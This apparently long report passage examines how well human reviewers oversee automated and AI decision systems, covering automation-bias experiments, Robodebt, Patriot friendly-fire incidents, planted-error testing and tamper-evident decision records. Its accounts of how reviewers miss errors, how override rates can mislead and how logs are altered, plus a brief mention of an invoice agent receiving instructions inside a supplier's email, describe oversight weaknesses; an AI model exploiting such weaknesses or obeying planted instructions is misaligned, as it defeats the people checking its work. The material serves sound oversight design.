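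Separate roles also make attacks harder, because someone who bribes a reviewer still has to get past the auditor. It is safer to let one person stop the system and require two to restart it, because if stopping it took two people, an attacker could keep it running by making one of them unavailable. Someone with a stolen login could still halt thousands of housing payments, so a stop should block new decisions and leave existing payments alone.

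## How often do human overseers catch the system's errors?

The benefits agency's staffing plan assumes that reviewers will recognise and correct the mistakes they see. Experiments suggest that people often don't, and that their success depends heavily on the task. Few testers in Anthropic's coding study refused a dangerous command, while radiologists in a 2026 experiment disagreed with about 70% of a language model's wrong diagnoses. The agency couldn't use either result to predict how well people would review benefits claims.

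### Early experiments

In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Those helped by a very reliable but imperfect computer did worse than those without help. They missed events that the computer had not pointed out (errors of omission) and followed its wrong recommendations even when accurate instruments contradicted them (errors of commission).

Ben Green and Yiling Chen gave people computer-generated risk scores for criminal defendants. People who saw the scores still predicted less accurately than the scores alone, and could not reliably tell how accurate the scores were. In 2020 Philipp Tschandl and colleagues found that good AI advice improved clinicians' diagnoses of skin lesions, but wrong advice made even experts less accurate.

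*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, aided by suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

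### Do people and AI do better together?

Catching errors improves a system only if the reviewer introduces fewer than they catch. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of results. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23).

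In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a reviewer would. The person and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

One of the experiments used the same screen and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
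|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. Those who struggled with the hotel reviews had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different experiments. They had AI agents find and read the papers, and checked samples of 30 themselves at each stage. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons also included the AI alone, and in those, people with AI again did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35).

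These averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace, because results varied widely and some experiments measured speed or creative quality rather than accuracy. But better AI has not removed the basic problem. Results were better in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task, which gives some support for dividing up a process before deciding where to put a person. The researchers caution that other features of those experiments may explain the difference.

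### Doctors and language models

Most of the detailed recent evidence comes from medicine. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had 50 doctors work through written cases, some with access to GPT-4. Access did not significantly improve the doctors' reasoning, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who used only conventional resources.

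Other researchers have planted errors in AI recommendations to see how doctors respond. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had each completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

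Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, so the loss on those cases was probably about 28 points, assuming the sound recommendations helped both groups equally. Consulting the advice was optional, and about 70% of the doctors did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The loss among them was probably larger.

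*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly how often doctors follow wrong advice. The researchers recruited 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, with step-by-step reasoning, or as the first in a list of five possibilities. The researchers did not correct the model's mistakes.

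When the model was wrong, radiologists who saw a single diagnosis gave the same wrong answer about 25% to 31% of the time, whether or not they also saw the model's reasoning. Those who saw a list of possible diagnoses gave the model's first answer 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list looks complete and so discourages doctors from considering other diagnoses. The model was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, so one or two unusual cases could have changed these percentages considerably. Radiologists who didn't repeat the model's wrong answer also didn't necessarily find the right one.

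### Failing to notice and failing to act

An overseer has to notice an error and then decide to correct it. If a benefits reviewer notices 80% of mistakes but corrects only half of those, the catch rate is 40%. The reviewer may be letting known mistakes stand because a supervisor complains about delays, but an agency that sees only the catch rate may conclude that the reviewer needs better training.

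The medical trials can't fully separate these failures. A doctor who repeats the model's wrong diagnosis may have missed the contrary evidence, or may have seen it and trusted the model more. In 2000, Skitka and colleagues attributed errors of omission to lapses in attention, and errors of commission to a mixture of overlooking information and believing that the computer's judgment was better.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants' data came from real people who had earlier done sums or played a game that involved repaying money. A third of the professionals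 decided alone, a third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, so participants largely did not have to spot the bias themselves.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. The fair AI removed this preference but did not reduce bias by nationality. The generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians.

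Even when the AI graded the first applicant in a pair two points higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as reluctance to use the AI, not automation bias. The AI's fairly weak influence on each choice was still enough to change which group did better overall.

The participants also had a reason to ignore the warning, because the researchers paid them according to how well the applicant they chose had performed, not for treating applicants equally. Most would have earned more by following either AI every time. An employer that rewards recruiters for filling jobs quickly creates a similar conflict. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Repeating the warning would not have given them that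 guidance.

### Do explanations help?

An explanation helps an overseer most when it makes the output easier to check. If software refuses a housing claim and cites the line on page 30 that it relied on, a reviewer can read that line in seconds. A fluent paragraph about the claimant's circumstances may make the refusal sound more convincing without making it easier to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research as finding that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task.

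Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect of explanations. Their 2026 meta-analysis linked explanations to larger improvements over people working alone, but those improvements could have come from people accepting more good advice rather than catching more bad advice.

Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, but there is little sign that the reasoning helped them catch more errors. Both groups followed wrong diagnoses about equally often. The reasoning group followed correct diagnoses slightly more often, and the model itself was right in 80% of cases when it had to reason step by step, compared with 75% otherwise. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning no longer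 had a significant advantage, although another statistical adjustment still favoured it.

### Deciding before seeing the output

If a reviewer has to record a decision before seeing the software's, any disagreement becomes visible. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that such methods reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but that people rated the most effective designs lowest.

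The method also takes time, since the reviewer has to do the whole task first, so it suits a few serious decisions much better than 10,000 claims a day. It may not matter much which opinion comes first. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements produced better diagnoses than conventional resources, but the trial did not show that doctors with AI did better than the AI alone.

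### Showing uncertainty

Warnings about particular cases have produced one of the clearest improvements in human oversight of a recent model. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, plus a traffic-light signal and an accuracy score for each recommendation. The signal was based on ratings from three language models from different families.

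The doctors with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, but the true benefit could plausibly be anything from about 1 to 14 points. Flawed advice lowered doctors' scores by 14 points in the 2025 trial, so warnings might recover around half the loss, although the two trials used different models and doctors.

The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it doesn't show which of them helped. The overall score also combines sound and flawed recommendations, so doctors could have improved on the flawed ones while becoming too suspicious of some sound ones. The light would also turn green on a wrong answer whenever the other three models made the same mistake, which could make doctors less likely to catch the error. In their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference. A separate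 check on each case may be more useful than the system's own confidence rating.

### Does training help?

In the 2025 trial in Pakistan, wrong advice still misled some doctors after 20 hours of training. Every doctor had received the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

A little familiarity with AI may even increase reliance on it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft was their own side's or an enemy's. They then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether the adviser was described as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

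Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. Among those advised by AI, the estimated rate was 19% for people least familiar with AI, 29% for those with intermediate familiarity and 22% for the most familiar. People also switched more often when the task was harder and less often when they had done well during practice.

These figures measure how often people changed their minds, not how often they caught errors. Someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, little better than guessing, so they often had good reason to take the advice. The experiment's evidence that people with some knowledge of AI defer to it more is stronger than its evidence that they are wrong to do so.

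Expertise in the task itself seems to offer more protection. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were misled less often than the beginners, though still in many cases. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a similar pattern in a breast-imaging simulation, where the odds of showing automation bias were about a tenth as high for more advanced trainees as for less advanced ones. The study had only 20 trainees, so the size of that difference is very uncertain. An agency choosing between a course on AI and more experienced benefits staff should probably prioritize experienced staff.

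### Holding people accountable

Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that people showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that the bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. The evidence on accountability is older and more limited than the evidence on warnings, and it doesn't show how much time the extra care would take in a busy office.

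What reviewers have to justify greatly affects whether they catch errors. The Polish clerks had to justify only their disagreements with the computer, which encouraged them to agree. People who must explain any wrong decision, including one the computer recommended, have a reason to check. Too much pressure, though, could frighten reviewers into rejecting good recommendations to show that they were paying attention.

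### What laboratory tasks leave out

Experimenters plant far more errors than most working systems make. In the 2025 trial, half the recommendations were wrong for the 22 doctors who received flawed advice, which produced 66 flawed cases, or three per doctor. If only 1 recommendation in 100 had been wrong, each doctor would have had to work through 300 cases to encounter that many.

Rare errors are probably harder to catch, because a reviewer who has just seen 200 correct outputs has little reason to expect the next to be wrong. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. A short experiment can't show whether people lose their skills over months of relying on a system.

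In other ways, real working conditions may help overseers catch errors. Trained staff can learn how a system usually behaves, ask a colleague or examine the patient again, and their mistakes have real consequences. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials have used written cases or structured tasks, where the doctor cannot gather information during a consultation.

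One trial in real clinics found no sign that doctors were copying an AI's assessments wholesale. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment with notes by those who had not. A program did little better than chance at telling the two sets apart, and there were no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The trial didn't test how doctors responded to planted errors, however, so it doesn't show how many errors they would have caught.

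### When the system is more accurate than its overseer

A reviewer who helps at first can start to do harm as the system improves. Suppose a reviewer rejects 70% of the system's wrong answers and 9% of its right ones, which is close to how the radiologists behaved with step-by-step reasoning. Assume also that every right answer they reject becomes wrong and, generously, that they correct every wrong answer they reject.

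| System's accuracy alone | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|
| 80% | 87% |
| 89% | 89% |
| 95% | 90% |
| 99% | 91% |

When the system is more than about 89% accurate, the reviewer rejects more correct answers than wrong ones. To improve a system that is 99% accurate while still catching 70% of its errors, the reviewer would have to reject fewer than 1 in 140 correct answers.

Reviewers' behaviour will also change as the system improves, sometimes for the worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which recruiters with high-quality AI read applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with deliberately imperfect AI. If reviewers trusted the system more, they would spoil fewer of its good answers but also catch fewer of its bad ones.

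If accuracy is the only goal, an organisation with a very good system should stop asking people to check every output and send them only the cases where they have information the system lacks. For example, a benefits reviewer who can phone the claimant may learn that a hospital stay explains a missing form. Where some mistakes do far more harm than others, a review that lowers overall accuracy may still be worth keeping.

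## How does control pass to the system without anyone deciding it?

Control can pass to a system even while the delegation rule still requires people to decide. This can happen when the caseload grows or an engineer changes the software, and nobody asks whether staff can still do what the rule requires. An organisation that stops checking a very accurate system, by contrast, has made a decision that someone can answer for.

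### When cases multiply and staff don't

Australia's Department of Human Services used to compare what benefit claimants said they earned with their tax records. Compliance officers then investigated the largest discrepancies, about 20,000 a year. From 2015 the department replaced much of this work with a scheme that became known as Robodebt. According to the Australian legal magazine LSJ, the department was sending more than 20,000 debt notices a week in the weeks before Christmas 2016. Even at an hour per case, checking that many would take 500 people working full time.

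Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, explains that the software divided a person's yearly income by 26 to estimate what they earned each fortnight. If the estimate didn't match what the person had reported, the software raised a debt. Suppose someone earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. From their yearly income of 26,000 dollars, the software would estimate 1,000 dollars for every fortnight, including those in which they truthfully reported earning nothing. An officer who checked the dates of the job would have seen that there was no debt. The method broke social security law, and 526,000 people received notices.

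Accounts differ on how much human checking remained. Information Age describes debts that the software raised automatically. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes employees who were formally responsible for reviewing the notices but often processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. Both accounts may be right, since the scheme went through several versions.

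Robodebt, which was not technically an AI system, is only a partial example of control passing without a decision, because officials chose to automate it. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* summed up the later royal commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". According to the EDPS account, there was one, at least formally, who could reject a notice but had little encouragement to do so. The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. It still continued until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's prudential regulator.

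### When advice becomes the rule

Overworked clerks in Polish job centres had to justify a profile only if they changed the computer's choice, and they rarely changed it. An early figure of just under 1 in 100 may have been too low, but later research still put the rate below 4%. According to EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Although the labour ministry had described the profile as advice, a manager's instruction could make it binding.

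Some clerks kept more control than these figures suggest. They influenced the result through the answers they entered, so the computer produced a profile they could accept and the software recorded no disagreement.

The ministry also changed the software after parliament had approved the scheme. It had tuned the scoring formula to put about 20% of unemployed people in the first profile, 60% in the second and 20% in the third, without telling legislators or the public. In 2015 it changed the targets to 15%, 70% and 15%. The ministry estimated in its own documents that this would affect the classification of more than 10% of unemployed people, or hundreds of thousands. The law and the clerks' power to refuse a result stayed the same. A clerk who had learned in 2014 which results to distrust could easily have kept applying those lessons to the new formula.

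Armed forces face a similar problem with software that recommends targets. The Cove reports that legal scholars are debating whether such software needs a new legal review each time someone updates, retrains or replaces the model. The re-review rule in the American directive on autonomous weapons mostly does not cover this software.

### How Patriot outgrew its tests

The American Patriot air-defence system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an insider's history of how automatic mode became normal. John Hawley, an Army research psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

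The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is more crowded and it is easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. But in the Gulf War of 1991, Iraqi Scud missiles left too little time for an operator to handle each engagement, so crews switched the automatic mode on. Anecdotal reports described close calls with friendly aircraft. The Army nevertheless came home confident in the system, and then reduced the crews' training and experience.

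When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, crews had learned to trust largely automatic software. That approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but a summary report by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft also worked very badly, as it had in many exercises.

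Patriot engaged all nine enemy missiles, almost certainly with success, but it also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Its excellent results against missiles were very little evidence of how safe it was around aircraft. Up to 60 Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the software mistook an aircraft for a missile once in a million observations, three million observations would produce three false alarms.

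Several steps together led to the loss of the F-18. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any shot, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Radar interference then produced the track of a missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the system fired once the launchers were ready. The interceptor found no missile and hit the F-18. According to Hawley, the officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the heat of the moment.

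An Army inquiry recommended a reprimand for that officer, which Hawley thinks was undeserved because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He had warned of such accidents in a 1992 paper, so he has some reason to see these as proof that he was right. But the Defense Science Board reached a similar view of the software and training, and it recommended more operator involvement and control. Hawley is less hopeful about that remedy, because people are very bad at staying alert through long quiet periods. An Army general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

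### Do people lose the skill to judge alone?

Patriot crews had also lost some of the skill they needed to disagree with the system. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which found that control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied". The briefing attributed this to the training, so it is not clear evidence that automation itself erodes skills.

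Colonoscopy offers a more direct test. Doctors look inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of 19 doctors who began using such software. In examinations done without it, the share in which they found at least one adenoma fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% before the software was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. But the study only compared two periods, and the patients or the workload may have changed between them.

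A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
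| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After statistical adjustment, neither group was significantly better or worse after the AI than before it. But the margin of error includes a fall of roughly five points in either group, nearly as large as the one in the 2025 study. Three of the less experienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Employers have reason to worry about loss of skill and should test their own staff for it, since neither study can predict the results.

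### What is known about Gaza and Iran

The Israeli military's use of AI in Gaza may be a much larger case of control passing to a system without anyone deciding it, but the most important facts are disputed. The Cove sets out both sides. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the military relied heavily on target lists produced by a system called Lavender and that officers approved its recommendations too quickly to verify them properly. The disputed figures include a review time of 20 seconds, an error rate of 10% and a list of 37,000 people.

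The military acknowledged that Lavender existed but denied that it was autonomous. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said such tools were "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it". It dismissed the reported figures as "baseless in fact".

If officers had checked all 37,000 names for 20 seconds each, it would have taken one person about 206 hours, or five weeks of work. At ten minutes each, it would have taken about three years. The Cove argues that the main problem remains however the dispute over numbers is resolved, because the military either had inadequate procedures or didn't document adequate ones well enough for outsiders to check. This is a fair criticism of the military's openness, but it doesn't establish that officers had stopped exercising judgment. Establishing that would require records of how long they spent on each name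 and how often they rejected one.

Less evidence is available about the 2026 strikes on Iran. Reports have blamed outdated data for the American strike on a girls' school, and AI-assisted weapons were reportedly used in the war. These reports don't establish that AI proposed the school as a target, or that an officer approved the strike without checking. Outdated data could mislead a human planner just as easily.

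### Why a low override rate proves nothing alone

An organisation can look for a silent transfer in its own records. Most would start with the override rate, but the same rate can describe opposite situations. Here are two offices that each handle 1,000 outputs:

| | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs corrected | Override rate | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent system, careful reviewer | 10 | 10 | 1% | 0 |
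| Poor system, absent-minded reviewer | 200 | 10 | 1% | 190 |

The same doubt applies to VioGén, the tool Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence. EDPS cites an external audit which found that officers followed the tool's recommendation in 95% of cases. They may have agreed with it or merely deferred to it. A low rate of overrides can also hide real human influence, as it did with the Polish clerks who steered the result through their answers.

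A change in the override rate is more informative than its level. If overrides fall from 6% to 1% in a year and nobody has improved the system, someone should find out why.

Review time helps to tell the two offices apart. A benefits agency that planned for four minutes per claim has a problem if half its reviews now take less than 90 seconds. Long review times are weaker evidence of care, because a reviewer can leave a file open during lunch. It therefore helps to log whether reviewers opened the documents.

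Blind cases measure how much the system's recommendation influences reviewers. The agency hides the recommendation for a random 200 claims and asks reviewers to decide them without it. Suppose they reach the system's answer in 80% of these claims but accept it in 98% of ordinary ones. The 18-point gap suggests that seeing the answer often changes their decision. It may change it for the better, so a senior officer who doesn't know which answer came from the system should settle the 40 disagreements.

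### Planting errors

The most direct test is to put known errors into the reviewers' queue and count how many they catch. Airports already do something similar with software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons and other threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments, then immediately shows the screener whether they spotted each one.

Suppose the benefits agency plants 60 errors over three months and its reviewers catch 48. The catch rate is 48/60, or 80%. With so few cases, chance alone could move that figure quite far:

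margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 60) ≈ 0.10

The true catch rate is therefore probably between 70% and 90%. Planting 240 errors would halve the margin to about 5 points.

The agency should set a minimum catch rate before it sees any results. If the system gets 200 of its 10,000 daily claims wrong, a catch rate of 80% lets 40 wrong decisions through each day, and a rate of 70% lets 60 through. If the authoriser decides that the appeals staff could correct at most 60 a day, the delegation rule sets the minimum at 70%, or 42 of the 60 planted errors.

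A score of 48 clears the floor. If reviewers catch only 39 in the next quarter, the system loses its permission that day to issue refusals after a four-minute review. New refusals wait until a person has decided them from the full file, existing payments continue, and the authoriser has to approve a new rule before the old arrangement can resume. As with the expiry date on a delegation rule, nobody has to win an argument to stop the system. Without a preset floor, managers facing a backlog would have a strong incentive to accept 39.

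The test will sometimes give the wrong result by chance. A team that catches 80% of errors on average would fall below 42 about 2% of the time, while one that catches only 60% would pass about 7% of the time. An agency that finds the risk of passing the weaker team too high can plant more errors or raise the floor.

The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Reviewers might catch all 40 absurd payments but only 8 of 20 refusals that overlook a hospital letter. They would still catch 48 of the 60 errors overall, but only 40% of the more damaging kind. Past appeals are a good source of realistic examples. The agency must also count the correct decisions that reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejected every decision would score 60 out of 60.

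### What planting errors costs

Reviewing 60 planted claims at four minutes each takes only four hours. Writing convincing ones takes longer, and someone has to replace them as reviewers learn to recognise them. Testing the team makes more sense than scoring individuals, because planting 60 errors for each of the agency's 84 reviewers would require 5,040 false claims and 336 hours of review.

The worst risk is that a planted error affects a real person. If a reviewer approves a false refusal and the letter reaches a real family, the test has caused the harm it was supposed to prevent. The agency should invent the claimants, and its software should block any planted claim from producing a letter or a payment. A hospital should never alter a current patient's record for a test, but it can use old scans with a known diagnosis instead.

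Planting errors also means deceiving staff. Anthropic did not tell the testers in its coding study which behaviour it was measuring. That is easier to defend in a one-off experiment than in someone's permanent job. An employer can tell reviewers that they will be tested without saying when, agree the terms with their representatives, and show reviewers each result soon after the test. The warning may make reviewers more careful, which is welcome as long as the tests continue.

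Managers should not use the scores to punish people, because a falling catch rate may mean that the agency has cut review time or that the screen hides the important line. Someone who repeatedly misses obvious errors despite having enough time may need training or different work, but a few planted claims are not enough evidence to decide that.

### Working without the system

None of these tests shows whether staff could manage if the system stopped. For that, an organisation needs drills in which people do the whole task without it. Before introducing the system, the organisation should record how well staff do the task, to have a baseline for later results. Drills can harm people, though. In the Norwegian trial, less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI than without it, so a hospital that switched the software off for practice might miss some. Testing doctors on recorded examinations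 would measure the same skill without that risk.

A drill also measures capacity. If deciding a benefits claim by hand takes 20 minutes, the agency's 84 reviewers can decide about 2,000 of the 10,000 claims that arrive each day. The agency has the authority to withdraw the whole delegation, but doing so would leave four fifths of new claimants waiting. Taking back only the 3,000 daily refusals, as the floor requires, would still need 125 reviewers, so the agency would have to find another 41 trained staff before it could credibly threaten to withdraw the delegation.

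## What records are needed to reconstruct a decision?

Planted errors show how well overseers perform in general. When a particular decision goes wrong, investigators need a decision record, which is stored data that lets them reconstruct what the system and the person each did. Investigators had unusually full records after an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018.

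### Reconstructing the Tempe crash

The woman was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own driving software, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) matched the software's logs with video from a camera that faced the operator:

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
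|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | | Looks up at the road |
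| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Takes the steering wheel |

To explain why the car failed to brake, investigators needed to know how Uber had designed the software as well as what the logs showed. Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently.

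The operator told investigators that her own phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet displaying information about the software. Data from the tablet showed that she hadn't touched it for the last 19 minutes. In the video, she put a phone in the console before setting off, and she spent 34% of the driving time on public roads looking down towards it. The phone was out of the camera's view, but records that police obtained from streaming companies showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip.

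Recordings can also understate what a driver could have seen and done in time. In the car's own video, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. But when police returned at the same time of night, an officer driving the same car could see a stand-in from 194 metres away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

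The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing causes. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and had reduced the crew from two operators to one. It could check videos of its operators but rarely did. A log of one trip wouldn't contain those management decisions, so a decision record needs to refer to the rules in force and the people who approved them.

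### The fields of a decision record

Suppose the benefits agency's system recommends refusing a housing claim because the claimant didn't return a form. A reviewer confirms the refusal, and the claimant appeals. A sufficient record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Delegation rule | Version 4, approved by the head of housing support. The system may recommend a refusal, but a reviewer must decide |
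| Inputs | The 31-page file as it stood at 10:02 on 12 May, with a hospital letter on page 30 |
| Model and settings | Version 2.3, with the instructions and thresholds then in use |
| Output and confidence | Refuse because a form is missing, 91% |
| What the reviewer was shown | The recommendation, the reason and a one-page summary that omitted the letter |
| Time open | 70 seconds, from 10:14:05 to 10:15:15. The reviewer did not open page 30 |
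| Action and reason | Reviewer 17 confirmed the refusal: "Form not returned" |
| Later corrections | On 9 June an appeals officer read the letter, reversed the refusal and reported the faulty summary |

Each field rules out a different mistake about what happened. If the agency stored only the current file, nobody could tell whether the letter had arrived before or after the refusal. If it didn't store the summary, the reviewer would look careless for missing a letter that wasn't on the screen. An investigator who saw the 70 seconds on record would also ask who had set the pace, since the agency had planned for four minutes.

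The record preserves what anyone trying to explain the output would need, though it doesn't itself explain why the model gave so little weight to the letter.

An AI agent needs more fields because it takes many steps and may receive instructions along the way. Zhu and Cai argue that the thing to assess is the model together with the software around it, the environment it acts on and whoever delegated the task. A record for the invoice agent should therefore include:

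- every instruction it received, including any in a supplier's email;
- its permissions at each step;
- each tool call, with the exact details sent and the reply;
- any approval, and the plan or action that the person approved.

Zhu and Cai also want the record to include evidence of success that doesn't come from the model. If the agent reports that it has paid a supplier, the record should also include the bank's confirmation. When several agents share a task, Darapaneni and colleagues propose one entry for every handoff between them, in a chain from the source data to the action and its effects. Without those entries, an investigator might find the agent that sent a payment to the wrong account but not the one that supplied the account number.

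### How can others trust the record?

Anyone who might be blamed for a decision has a reason to alter the record. Accurate time stamps are a basic protection, and they require every system involved to keep the same time. Even in the Tempe crash, a slight communication delay left it unclear whether the car had begun its planned slowdown before the operator took the wheel.

Append-only storage lets staff add entries but not change or delete old ones. An appeals officer who corrects a refusal, for example, adds a new entry, and the original refusal stays visible.

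A chain of hashes makes tampering detectable. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from some data, and changing even one character of the data produces a different code. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(content of entry *n* + hash of entry *n* − 1)

With made-up hashes shortened to four characters, part of the log might be:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash |
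|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:14:05, file opened | 0000 | 7f3a |
| 2 | 10:15:15, refusal confirmed | 7f3a | c91e |
| 3 | 10:15:16, letter sent to printer | c91e | 04bd |

Suppose a manager changes the time in entry 2 to 10:18:15, so that the review seems to have taken four minutes. The hash of entry 2 becomes, say, 5d20, which doesn't match the c91e stored in entry 3. The manager could recalculate every later hash to hide the change. The agency can prevent this by sending the latest hash to an outside auditor every evening, because the manager can't alter the auditor's copy.

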